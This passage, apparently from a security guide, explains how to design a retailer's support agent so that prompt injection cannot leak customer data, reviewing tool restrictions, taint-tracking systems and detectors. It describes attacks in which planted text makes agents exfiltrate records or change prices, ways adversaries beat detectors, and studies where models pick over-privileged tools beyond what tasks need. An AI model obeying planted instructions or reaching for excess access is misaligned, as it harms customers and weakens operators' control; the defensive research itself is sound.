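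The last question is hard to answer completely. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the ways a tool can pass data to an outsider "almost limitless", because any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image. A link that a person has to click can carry it too. Data can also leave through other agents. If the courier has an agent reading its mailbox, a message to the courier puts Anna's address into a system the retailer knows nothing about.

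Once the lists exist, the retailer has to compare them. In July 2026, Microsoft advised businesses to analyse an agent's aggregate permissions, because the danger often lies in several "reasonable" roles that together allow a high-impact chain of actions. Its example is an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, where each connection may look low-risk on its own. The retailer's table has six things the agent can read and eight ways data can leave, which makes 48 combinations. A reviewer can check in a morning whether a flow rule allows each one. OpenAI recommends the same kind of review and gives the example of an agent that, like the retailer's, can access sensitive data and send data externally, which creates a path for disclosure.

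The inventory goes out of date quickly. An update may add a write action to a connector that could only read, and OpenAI advises keeping such an action switched off until its owner has reviewed it. Businesses also widen permissions themselves. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick. When they later want the agent to fix the problems it reports, they grant it write access without redesigning the role.

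### Two quick tests

The best-known test for an agent's combined permissions is Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. The retailer's agent has all three. According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through such an agent, and people who connect tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the combination.

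Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on the Chromium rule that the Spanish regulator also cites. Like the regulator's version, it allows an agent only two of three properties. Both versions include essentially the same first two properties, untrustworthy input and access to sensitive systems or private data. Meta's third property is the ability to change state or communicate externally, while the regulator's is acting automatically. Meta's version is broader than the trifecta because "change state" covers an agent that deletes an order or alters an address without sending anything. An agent that needs all three properties within one session should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

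Meta considers an email assistant that a spam message could hijack. The owner can let it read only messages from trusted senders, give it no private data, or restrict what it sends, either by allowing only trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. Restricting what it sends is the most useful option for the retailer. The retailer can't vouch for 50,000 customers, but it can allow each reply to go only to the customer whose record the agent has open. An attacker who takes over the agent would then receive only his own information, such as his delivery date.

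Removing untrusted text suits other agents better than a support agent. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting, off by default, that stops Microsoft's assistant from using emails from outside the organisation. A company could sensibly turn it on for an assistant that helps staff with internal documents, but a support agent with that setting would have no tickets to answer. The setting also checks only the sender's domain, so a stranger's text could still get through if a colleague forwards the email.

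The retailer also cannot count on a filter to make the untrusted text safe. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes how a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, and human participants in a contest with a $20,000 prize fund beat all 12.

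An agent can pass both tests and still disclose customer data. Suppose the retailer replaced email with a menu for logged-in customers and removed all free text from what the agent reads. The agent would then have only two of the properties, but it could still add a line about Ben's last order to its reply to Anna, because that mistake requires only the ability to read and send. *When Safe Skills Collide* lists the combination of reading files and sending to the network as dangerous on its own. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

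The rule can also permit unsafe agents that have no access to private data. Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. If the retailer's agent could cancel orders but not read customer records, a planted instruction could still cause real damage.

The tests can therefore rule out a design, but passing them is not enough reason to approve it. An agent with all three properties needs changes before launch, and one with only two still needs its permissions narrowed, as described below.

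### Narrowing what the agent can read

The retailer's query tool takes a search term from the model and returns whole records. A safer tool takes no customer name or number from the model. When an email arrives, the host matches the sender to a record, carries out whatever identity check the retailer requires and stores the customer number with the ticket. The model can then request "delivery status", and the host adds the customer number. Because the model can't specify a customer, a planted instruction can't make it look up somebody else.

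The AI travel agent in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) could fetch strangers' bookings because the model supplied the reservation number. Each call returned only one record, but the agent could repeat the call with different numbers.

The same agent had permission to update reservations, so that customers could change their dates or add guests. The permission covered every field, including the price. With a planted instruction, the testers changed a $1,000 price to $0. Tenable advises businesses to restrict access to particular fields or values and to split data stores by sensitivity, even if they have to restructure the data. For the retailer, this means replacing the whole-record query with a few fixed views:

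| View | Fields it returns | Ticket type |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Carrier, tracking number, delivery day | Delivery question |
| Invoice | The invoice for one order | Request for a copy |
| Parcel trace | Name, address, phone number, tracking number | Lost parcel |

No view contains staff notes. The agent's account in the CRM should be able to read only these views. If the account can still open the whole record and the host removes the extra fields afterward, a fault in the host can expose the whole record.

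The retailer also has to check whether the views give the agent enough data. It can replay a few hundred old tickets with one field or tool removed and see whether the agent can still finish them. *PRISM* (2026) automates this idea for tools, defining how necessary a tool is by how much the probability of completing the task changes when the tool is removed. This suits a new agent because older methods of designing roles start from records of who was granted which permissions, and a new agent has none.

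Removing one field at a time can mislead the tester. If either the tracking number or the order number is enough to find a parcel, removing just one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. The tester would have to try combinations of fields, and ten fields have 1,024 combinations. *PRISM* tests a sample of them and trains a model to estimate the rest. With three ticket types and a handful of fields, the retailer can test combinations by hand. Any sample of tickets will miss rare ones, so a field that looks unnecessary may be needed later, for example in December.

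In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) doubt that fixed rules like these can keep up with changing tasks. They propose a "data minimiser", a component that decides which personal details to pass on for each task and improves its policy by observing the results. Their concern applies mainly to a personal assistant that might book a flight one hour and fill in a medical form the next. A support agent does the same few jobs all day, and a manager can read and correct a list of views much more easily than a learned policy.

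A daily limit on the total number of records the agent can read reduces the damage if the matching fails. If the host allowed the agent 600 different records a day, 50% more than it normally needs, copying the whole database would take 84 days, which is long enough for all but very poor monitoring to detect it. However, the limit might stop the agent from handling genuine tickets during a sale, or let an attacker block the agent by flooding it with requests.

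### Removing the broad tool

Unusual tickets sometimes need the whole record. A team could keep the original query tool for these tickets and tell the agent to use the narrow views whenever they suffice. Two experiments measured how well models follow this kind of preference.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, wrote 544 scenarios, each with one task and six tools that could all complete it. Three ordinary tools had only the authority the task required. Three powerful tools had extra authority, such as acting as an administrator, skipping an approval step or exposing extra data. The powerful tools always worked, but the first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and a second call worked. The researchers counted a failure when an agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

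Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B reached 64.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. The retailer's choice most closely resembles the 99 scenarios where the powerful tools exposed more data than the task needed. In those scenarios, rates ranged from 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5 percent for Qwen3-8B.

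Errors made the agents more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, the retailer's agent might search the full customer database if the delivery view were unavailable for a minute.

General safety training did not stop models from using excessive privileges. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's harmfulness score from 67.4 to 10.5 percent, but that model's use of excessive privileges fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent. In another model, excessive use rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Instructing models to follow least privilege and retry at the same privilege level helped, but less so once tools had started to fail. Training models specifically to avoid excessive privileges worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's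 rate to 27.0 percent. However, few retailers can retrain the model they rent, and 27 percent would still be far too high for customer records.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested whether agents choose over-privileged tools because they can't tell which tools are powerful. They reran the 544 scenarios on eight models with a note added to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The notes reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Notes of the same length about response times had no such effect, so the models were reacting to the content.

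On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the agent's use of the powerful tool until it had tried the ordinary ones, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Combining the notes with an instruction worked better, and seven of the eight models completed more tasks without any powerful tool. In the best case, the share of tasks completed this way rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. Even then, the agent used a powerful tool or failed to finish in almost half the scenarios.

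Both experiments used simulated tools, and companies have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about an agent launched today. The scenarios also made failures far more common than they would be in a well-run support system. Still, Parkinson and colleagues describe their notes as a complement to enforcement, not a replacement for it. The retailer can avoid relying on the notes by not giving the agent the broad tool, while staff keep it and handle the tickets that need it.

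### Narrowing where the agent can send

The Maester testing suite's configuration check *AI agents should not send email with AI-controlled inputs* flags an agent as a high-severity risk if a model can influence the recipient, subject or body of its emails. It recommends restricting recipients to a fixed list, or allowlist. This works well for an agent that writes to a few colleagues. An allowlist of the retailer's 50,000 customers would block outsiders, but the agent could still send Anna's record to any of the other 49,999, and anyone can join the list by placing an order.

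The retailer can instead remove the recipient from the model's control, as it did with the customer number. The send tool becomes a reply tool whose only input is the text, and the host takes the address from the record attached to the ticket. A separate tool contacts the courier, always at the address in the courier's contract, and the host fills in the four fields that the flow-rule table allows. Neither tool accepts CC or BCC addresses. The retailer should also close the other exits in its inventory by sending plain text only, removing links the agent writes, and having the host attach invoices.

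Willison notes that when researchers report this kind of attack on a commercial product, the vendor usually locks down the route the data took. A business that connects its own tools can't rely on a vendor to do this, because only the business knows which routes its combination of tools has opened.

Even with the recipient fixed, the text of an email can still cause harm. Suppose an attacker forges Anna's address and writes, "Please confirm that I should pay the outstanding customs fee at this site." If the agent repeats the request in its answer, no customer data leaks, but Anna receives a fraudulent message from the retailer's genuine support address and has good reason to believe it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives a similar case, in which an agent faithfully follows its plan to summarise a report for a chief executive and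 passes on the malicious text an attacker put in the report.

Templates prevent this. The model selects the "parcel delayed" template, and a program inserts the carrier and the delivery day. The body then contains nothing the model wrote, which would also satisfy Maester's check. However, a template may not answer the customer's exact question. If Anna asked whether the grinder would arrive before her trip on Friday, she would receive only the delivery day. The retailer could use templates for the most common questions and allow free text for the rest, but the free-text replies would need closer checks.

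Volume caps limit the damage when another setting fails. One reply per ticket and 600 emails a day would be enough for normal work. An email cap does little without a limit on how many records the agent can read, because a single email can leak many records. Zenity's replica put dozens into one message.

### Narrowing when each tool is available

Even the narrow tools don't all need to be available at once. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub. A common type of access token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that, but the user's next task might be to repair some code, which requires write access. Any fixed set of permissions that covers all the tasks therefore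 gives the agent more access than most of them need.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend planning the steps before the agent reads any outside text, and giving it only the tool it needs at each step. In their example, an agent first calculates a total and then emails the result. It has no email tool during the calculation, so an instruction planted in the figures can't make it send anything. For the retailer, the host could offer the delivery view first, withdraw it once the answer arrives, and only then offer the reply tool.

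Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a stricter version. Their system hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised it. Sending email is authorised once the recipient is confirmed. They built a simulated office with 100 tools and planted instructions in 80 tasks, using three wordings per task, for 240 attacks. To measure the worst case, they replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if the tool it named was visible.

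| Tools the agent could see | Attacks that triggered a risky tool | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the words of the request | 100% | 100% |
| Those it had enough information to use | 75% | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step | 25% | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step, with risky tools hidden until authorised | 0% | 100% |

Seven real language models gave the same results as the simple program on the last two rows. The results matched because of the design. Filtering by need alone left a risky tool visible in the 20 of 80 tasks where it offered a shortcut. Hiding the tool made the attack impossible, since a model can't call a tool that the host refuses to run. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, the risk ratings and the attacks themselves, and had not yet tried the system on anyone else's tests.

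The system also chooses between routes to a goal by scoring each one and picking the lowest score. The score is the number of steps plus a risk penalty multiplied by λ, a factor the operator sets. The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. Suppose one route takes four safe steps and another takes a single high-risk step. With λ at 0.5, the risky route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe route scores 4, so the system picks the risky one. The task then fails because the high-risk tool is still hidden for lack of authorisation. With λ at 1, the risky route scores 5, so the system picks the safe one. In the experiment, the system let no attack through at the lower setting, but it blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool.

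Hiding the risky tools only helps if planted text cannot grant the authorisation. In tests where planted text could mark the recipient as confirmed, attacks succeeded 25 percent of the time, as if the tools had never been hidden. The retailer's host should therefore set this mark itself, after matching the sender to a record. The agent should not be able to set it because an email says "my identity has already been verified".

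Hiding a tool until it is needed also doesn't limit how the agent uses it once it appears, as Iyer and Suresh Babu point out. By the time the retailer's agent gets its reply tool, its context may contain both Anna's data and the attacker's instruction. If the tool accepted any address, the agent could email her data to the attacker when it was supposed to send the reply. Hiding the tool can therefore supplement a fixed recipient but can't replace it.

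Credentials need time limits too. OpenAI recommends giving each task its own token, which the system exchanges for short-lived credentials that work for one resource and one action. The credentials should stay outside the model's context, because a planted instruction could get the agent to reveal any that are in it. Microsoft suggests making only the extra access temporary and keeping the agent's identity the same from task to task, so that it is easier to manage over its lifetime. It warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily end its access, because a token it has already passed to another service may still work.

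Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to the agent itself. In their design, a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outsiders. It starts a temporary agent for each task, gives it only the data the task needs and deletes it afterwards. If an attacker takes over the temporary agent, the effect ends with the task. The retailer gets most of this benefit by starting a fresh context for every ticket and turning off any memory that carries over.

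### Counting the pairs again

The original agent could send any of 50,000 records to any of 50,000 customer addresses. The table shows how many of these record-address combinations remain possible as the retailer adds the restrictions, on a day with 400 tickets, each from a different customer.

| Restrictions in force | Records within reach | Customer addresses within reach | Pairs | Outside addresses |
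|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2.5 billion | Any |
| Reading tied to the ticket | 400 | 50,000 | 20 million | Any |
| Sending tied to the ticket as well | 400 | 400 | 160,000 | Courier only |
| All access ends with the ticket | 1 at a time | 1 at a time | 400 | Courier only |

In the third row, access from earlier tickets stays open until the end of the day, so the agent could still send Ben's delivery details to Anna. If access expires with each ticket, only the 400 pairs in which customers receive their own data remain.

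Narrowing only the agent's read permission or only its send permission achieves much less than narrowing both. If the retailer fixed the recipient as the customer's registered address but kept the broad query tool, an attacker with a customer account could ask for all 50,000 records and have them sent to his own registered address. If the retailer limited reading to the record of the customer on the ticket but left the recipient open, a planted instruction could make the agent send that record to any address.

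The count records only whether each pair exists, so it doesn't show the benefit of the narrow views. With the delivery view, the remaining pair covers three fields instead of Anna's whole record.

### What still gets out and what stops working

These settings assume that the host attaches the right record. If the CRM has merged two customers named Anna Weber, or a married couple shares one email address, the agent will send one person's data to another and none of the restrictions will stop it. Someone who has broken into Anna's mailbox can also write to the agent as Anna and read the replies.

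An attacker can combine information from separate replies, even when each reply obeys the rules for its own ticket. One reply might reveal a delivery day, another an invoice, and a third that a parcel went to a new address. Surapani and colleagues call limits on this accumulation "aggregation bounds" and identify them as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. A cap on tickets per customer helps a little, but the retailer can't set it low enough to stop a patient attacker without turning away customers whose parcels really have gone missing.

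Free-text replies also remain a risk. When Anna's parcel is lost, the agent has her phone number to give to the courier, and no fixed setting stops it from also including the number in its reply to her. That disclosure would be harmless, but preventing harmful ones requires a check that compares each message with what the agent has read.

Some legitimate requests will fail:

- A customer writes from a new email address.
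- Someone who received a gift asks when it will arrive.
- A café's bookkeeper asks about an invoice that the owner ordered.
- The courier has swapped two parcels, and sorting it out requires both customers' records.
- A manager wants a summary of the week's complaints.

A member of staff can handle the first four. The manager's summary needs a separate agent that can read many tickets but cannot send email outside the company. This agent also reads text from strangers, so its summary should appear without links or images.

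The retailer can estimate the extra work before launch by checking a month of old tickets against these limits. If one ticket in 20 fell outside them, staff would receive about 20 a day. The number matters because, as OpenAI warns, controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives. An employee with 60 such tickets and no tool for them may start pasting customer records into a chatbot of her own.

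## Enforcing the rules on data as it moves from query to email

Because of the limits on the retailer's two tools, staff have to handle some tickets themselves. In one such ticket, the courier swapped two parcels, so Anna received Ben's saucepan and Ben received her coffee grinder. An agent handling this ticket would have to read both customers' records and email more than one person, so whether each email was safe would depend on what the agent had already read.

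Label tracking, also known as taint tracking, keeps track of where the data in an email came from. The host labels each record when the agent reads it, and anything the agent derives from the record gets the same label. Before an email is sent, the host checks its label against the recipient and blocks the email if the flow rules do not allow it.

### Two records and three emails

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that can label data with the set of people allowed to read it. The retailer's host could build this set from the flow-rule table and the purpose of the ticket. When the purpose is to trace a parcel, a customer's name, address, phone number and tracking number may go to that customer and to the courier. Anna's parcel details therefore get the label {Anna, courier}, and Ben's get {Ben, courier}.

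Text based on both records may go only to recipients in both sets:

{Anna, courier} ∩ {Ben, courier} = {courier}

The host keeps one label for the agent's whole context and updates it after every read.

| What the agent does | Label on the context afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Anna's parcel details | {Anna, courier} | |
| Emails Anna that it is looking for her grinder | {Anna, courier} | Allowed |
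| Reads Ben's parcel details | {courier} | |
| Emails Anna that Ben has her grinder, with his address | {courier} | Blocked |
| Emails the courier to ask for an exchange | {courier} | Allowed |

The host blocks the email with Ben's address because Anna is not in the set {courier}. It would do the same if the agent had paraphrased the address or translated it into French, because the label depends on what the agent read, not the words it wrote. The agent's reason for writing the email doesn't matter either. It might have misjudged what Anna needs to know, or followed an instruction hidden in her complaint.

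CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses similar information. *SPA* (2026) reports that CaMeL attaches to each value a record of its source and permitted recipients, and that each tool has its own rules for checking that record. In both systems, ordinary program code makes the decision, so a planted instruction can't make it grant an exception.

Surapani and colleagues explain why the check belongs at the tool call. They distinguish a graph of authority, which records who delegated what to whom, from a graph of information, which records where content came from and where it can go. A permission check uses only the graph of authority. Just before a tool runs, a system can use both graphs to decide whether the agent may send an email and whether this content may go to this recipient.

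FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise her emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in her mailbox to an attacker. Reading this untrusted email makes the agent's context untrusted, and a strict policy then forbids any consequential action, such as emailing an outsider.

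The retailer cannot use this strict policy because every ticket begins with untrusted text, so the host would block all 400 replies a day. FIDES also supports a narrower policy, in which the decision to send and the recipient must come from trusted sources but the message may depend on untrusted text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that a web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe if an instruction in it determines an email's recipient. The retailer can meet the narrower policy by having the host decide when to reply and take the address from the customer's record.

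Labels do not stop every leak. Costa and colleagues prove that their basic method prevents secret data from flowing directly to people who aren't allowed to see it, but an observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something from them. They chose this weaker guarantee because preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost any outgoing message after the agent had read private data.

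### A budget of exits for each piece of data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels each piece of data with a budget, which lists the exits through which the data may still leave. An exit combines an action with its scope, such as sending email to one address or writing files in one folder. In the paper's example, an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with public news. The salaries may appear on the user's screen but may not leave over the web, so the same limit applies to the summary.

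When a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output's budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the largest budget the operator allows for anything the tool produces. Since every step is an intersection, a budget can shrink but never grow. So if ChainCaps allows an email without a special exemption, every source that contributed to the email had permission from the start to be sent that way. The proof assumes that the operator has described the tools correctly and that all the relevant data passes through ChainCaps.

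The researchers tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, running each task three times on each of five models. Without it, every model completed all the ordinary tasks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
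| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The check added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each tool call. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used routes that ChainCaps could not fully observe, such as a script that the agent wrote to run later or a chain of operating system commands. The retailer's agent has no access to a command line, so it could not use those routes. Jiang and colleagues chose tasks in which permitted calls combine into a leak, so the rates without ChainCaps do not show how often ordinary agents leak data.

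The results depended heavily on the manifests, the files in which an operator describes what each tool reads, where it can send data and what it may pass on. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack without stopping any ordinary work. Manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9 percent of attacks. Naive ones blocked only 27.3 percent and prevented half of the ordinary tasks. The retailer needs manifests for only five tools (the three query views, the reply tool and the courier tool), but writing them for an agent connected to a hundred tools would be much harder.

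Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks to compare ChainCaps with earlier designs. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5 percent of attacks and a version of FIDES blocked 16.1 percent. They argue that one sensitivity label per value is a clumsy way to specify which of several exits the value may use. With m exits, an operator would need 2^m labels to express every combination, whereas a budget needs only m yes-or-no entries. However, they modelled FIDES with simple sensitivity labels, and the original design also allows labels that list the permitted readers. The comparison is therefore evidence for lists of permitted recipients over simple labels such as "secret", but it provides little evidence about which complete system is better.

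### Rules about the path

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a framework that uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every agent and tool whatever the agent decides. SEAgent builds a graph of each task, with an arrow for every transfer of information between a user, an agent, a tool or a database. Before a tool call runs, SEAgent searches the graph for a forbidden path. One of its rules blocks the email tool if any path leads to it from a tool that returned highly sensitive personal data, however many steps lie between them.

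This rule would stop the retailer's agent from sending Anna's record to a stranger, but it would also stop the agent from sending Anna her own delivery date. Ji and colleagues note that operators can add conditions, such as a list of trusted email domains. Such a list would not help the retailer, because attackers can use the same public email services as its customers. The retailer would need a condition that compares the recipient's address with the address in the customer's record.

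On AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14 percent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also blocked every attack in another set, InjecAgent, whose data theft cases send the stolen data out through an email tool. SEAgent has a rule covering that route, so the result confirms that the rule works but does not show that SEAgent would catch data leaving by a route that no rule covers. By default, SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, whereas the last row of the retailer's flow-rule table denies such calls.

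SEAgent interfered little with ordinary work. It raised no false alarms on tasks that needed one or two tools and stopped 5.13 percent of those that needed three or more. The share of correct tool calls fell from 79.27 to 71.34 percent on two-tool tasks but rose slightly on the others. In a separate test with several agents, checking the rules took less than 6 milliseconds on average.

There were only two such false alarms. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unverified, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. A support agent follows the same pattern on every ticket, reading a stranger's email and then acting. If the retailer labelled incoming email as unverified and the reply tool as moderately sensitive, SEAgent's standard rule against planted instructions would block every reply. The retailer would have to rewrite the rule to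 get a similarly low rate of false alarms.

### When one record blocks the next reply

After the agent has read Ben's details, the label covers everything it writes from that context. The host would therefore block not only his address but also a message to Anna that doesn't identify him, such as "The courier took your grinder to the wrong address and will collect it tomorrow." In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove that no further reading can lift such a block, because each read can only shrink the set of permitted recipients or leave it unchanged.

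Starting each ticket with a fresh context prevents most of these blocks. In *ChainCaps*, resetting the budget between tasks cut false alarms on the hardest legitimate tasks from 45 to 20 percent. But a fresh context does not help when a single ticket involves two customers.

**Keeping data out of the planner's context.** *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans the task and calls tools but never sees untrusted or confidential data. A second, isolated model reads that data but has no tools.

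In FIDES, when a tool returns data that would narrow the context's label, the host stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The retailer's agent could then write to the courier, "Please exchange the parcels in trace_1 and trace_2," and the host would insert the details. Because Ben's details never entered the planning model's context, the label would still be {Anna, courier} and the agent could still write to Anna.

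Sometimes the planning model needs a fact from the hidden data, such as whether Ben has reported a wrong parcel. FIDES lets it send a question to the isolated model, whose answer must fit a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so an operator might release it where free text would be too risky. But 34 such answers are enough to reveal any ten-digit phone number, because 2^34 is more than ten billion. The retailer would therefore have to limit the number of questions on each ticket.

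With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same policies, it also completed more tasks on average than a basic agent, by 8 percent with the model GPT-4o and 16 percent with o1. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES no longer stopped the attacks, and its extra components reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3 percent. Both models are now old, and Kravchenko and colleagues found that current leading models resist AgentDojo's planted instructions without any defence. A perfect score on AgentDojo is therefore weaker evidence that a new system's defences work than it was in 2025.

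Separating the models protects the plan but not necessarily the values in it. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on CaMeL with an agent that controls a front door. The homeowner asked it to give her daughter access, using an ID in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but an attacker had added text to the message that replaced the daughter's ID with his, and the agent let him in. A rule against taking IDs from messages would have stopped him, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's request. The retailer's agent would face a similar problem if a customer's email could supply the address for a reply.

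The alternative is declassification, which releases a small part of the data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. For example, an agent needs declassification to tell Anna that her parcel went to another address, and endorsement to let her email change where the retailer sends a replacement.

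In APPA, declassification starts when the monitor blocks a call. The monitor searches for an approved way to complete the task and reports the options to the agent. If the obstacle is the recipient, an authorised person or program can approve that exact email, or a trusted program can remove the confidential parts. The agent can also avoid the problem by reading the record in a branch, a temporary copy of its context.

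For the swapped parcels, the agent would open Ben's record in a branch that could return only one of three fixed values, "swapped", "lost" or "delayed". The host would then delete the branch. The branch has to start with the label of the original context. Otherwise, the agent could read confidential data, carry it into an unlabeled branch and send it from there.

A fixed list limits how much the branch can reveal, but the answer can still be private or false. A planted instruction in Ben's record could still make the branch return "lost" when the parcels were swapped. Someone at the retailer also has to decide that a customer may learn her parcel was swapped, and add this rule to the flow-rule table. The rule would let each customer learn about the courier's mistake without learning who the other customer is.

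Kravchenko and colleagues measured how much these options help an agent finish its work. On 20 simulated office tasks, each run ten times, an agent using the model GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88 percent with APPA. It completed 35 percent without the reports on how to resolve a block, and 56.5 percent without branches. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so most of the lost work came from blocking the agent without giving it a way to continue.

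Across three models and two sets of tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA. Task completion with APPA ranged from 64.2 to 91 percent, depending on the model and the set of tests. Two configurations based on FIDES did much worse on the office tasks, completing 36 to 46 percent while 26 to 35 percent of attacks succeeded. However, their policies lacked several of the rules the tasks were designed to test, including limits on the exact recipient. The 1,320 runs also repeat only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

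A single approval should not turn into a permanent permission. In APPA, an approval applies to one exact call and leaves the label unchanged. *ChainCaps* uses a signed token that works once, for one request and the data behind it. When SEAgent prompts the user about a suspicious path, it offers the option "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception. If the exception covered the path from the CRM to the email tool without naming the recipient, one click could exempt every later email.

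**Checking output with a separate model.** *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) labels the context as soon as the agent reads a protected record, then gives the record and the proposed output to a separate model. That model approves the output only if its meaning is unrelated to the record. The paper reports very low leakage and attributes this partly to asking the model a simple yes-or-no question. The method also relies on label tracking, which runs outside the model, where an attacker can't manipulate it.

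This design suits data that should never leave, but the retailer must also send some data to certain outsiders. The checker would block a message giving the courier Anna's address, because the message is related to her record. The checker is also a language model, and an attacker may have influenced the text it reads. If the retailer used a checker, it would have to run after the flow rules, and it could only block emails, never release them.

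### Scanners that judge by content

Many businesses already have data loss prevention (DLP) software or prompt injection detectors. Both have to infer from a message's content whether it is a problem, whereas a label records where the data came from.

| Control | What it examines | What it can miss | What it can block by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLP | The text of an outgoing email | A paraphrase, or ordinary data going to the wrong person | Anna's phone number in an email to the courier |
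| Injection detector | The text the agent reads | A reworded instruction, or an error with no attacker | An email from a customer who quotes a scam and asks if it is genuine |
| Label | The origin of the data and the recipient | Data with a missing or incorrect label | A harmless reply that the agent wrote after reading two records |

If the agent tries to email Anna's phone number to the courier and then to a stranger, the number looks the same both times, so a scanner that examines only the text must allow both emails or block both. With the label, the system allows the email to the courier and blocks the one to the stranger. Context can also mislead a scanner, as when DLP software let the stolen data through in the ShareLeak test.

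Paraphrases are harder for DLP to detect. If the agent tells Anna that her grinder is "with the man above the bakery opposite the station", the message contains no street name or phone number, but it still discloses where Ben lives. Kravchenko and colleagues consider content filters a useful addition to rules on sources and recipients, but not a replacement for them, partly because a filter can miss a paraphrase and partly because agents also leak data through faulty reasoning when nobody is attacking them.

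According to Ji and colleagues, attackers can use optimisation to find text that gets past a machine-learning injection detector, and a language model that guards another can follow the planted instruction. A detector is still useful as an alarm. If it flags a complaint about a toaster, the host can pass the ticket to a member of staff. If it misses the instruction, the label still limits where the agent can send Anna's data.

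DLP can also catch mistakes that labels miss. Suppose an employee accidentally pasted Ben's phone number into Anna's record. The host labels the whole record as Anna's, so the flow rules let the agent send her the number. A scanner that compares outgoing phone numbers with the CRM would detect that this one belongs to someone else. DLP can also help if Anna writes her card number in an email. The label allows the agent to quote the number back to her, but DLP can recognise it and remove it.

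### One agent to read and another to send

Giving one agent the query tool and another the reply tool does not separate the two permissions if the agents can exchange text. Suppose the reading agent writes to the sending agent, "Anna's grinder is with Ben Novak, 12 Lindenstrasse." If that message carries no label, the sending agent's context has no record of where the address came from, and a check on the reply tool has no basis for blocking an email that gives Anna the address.

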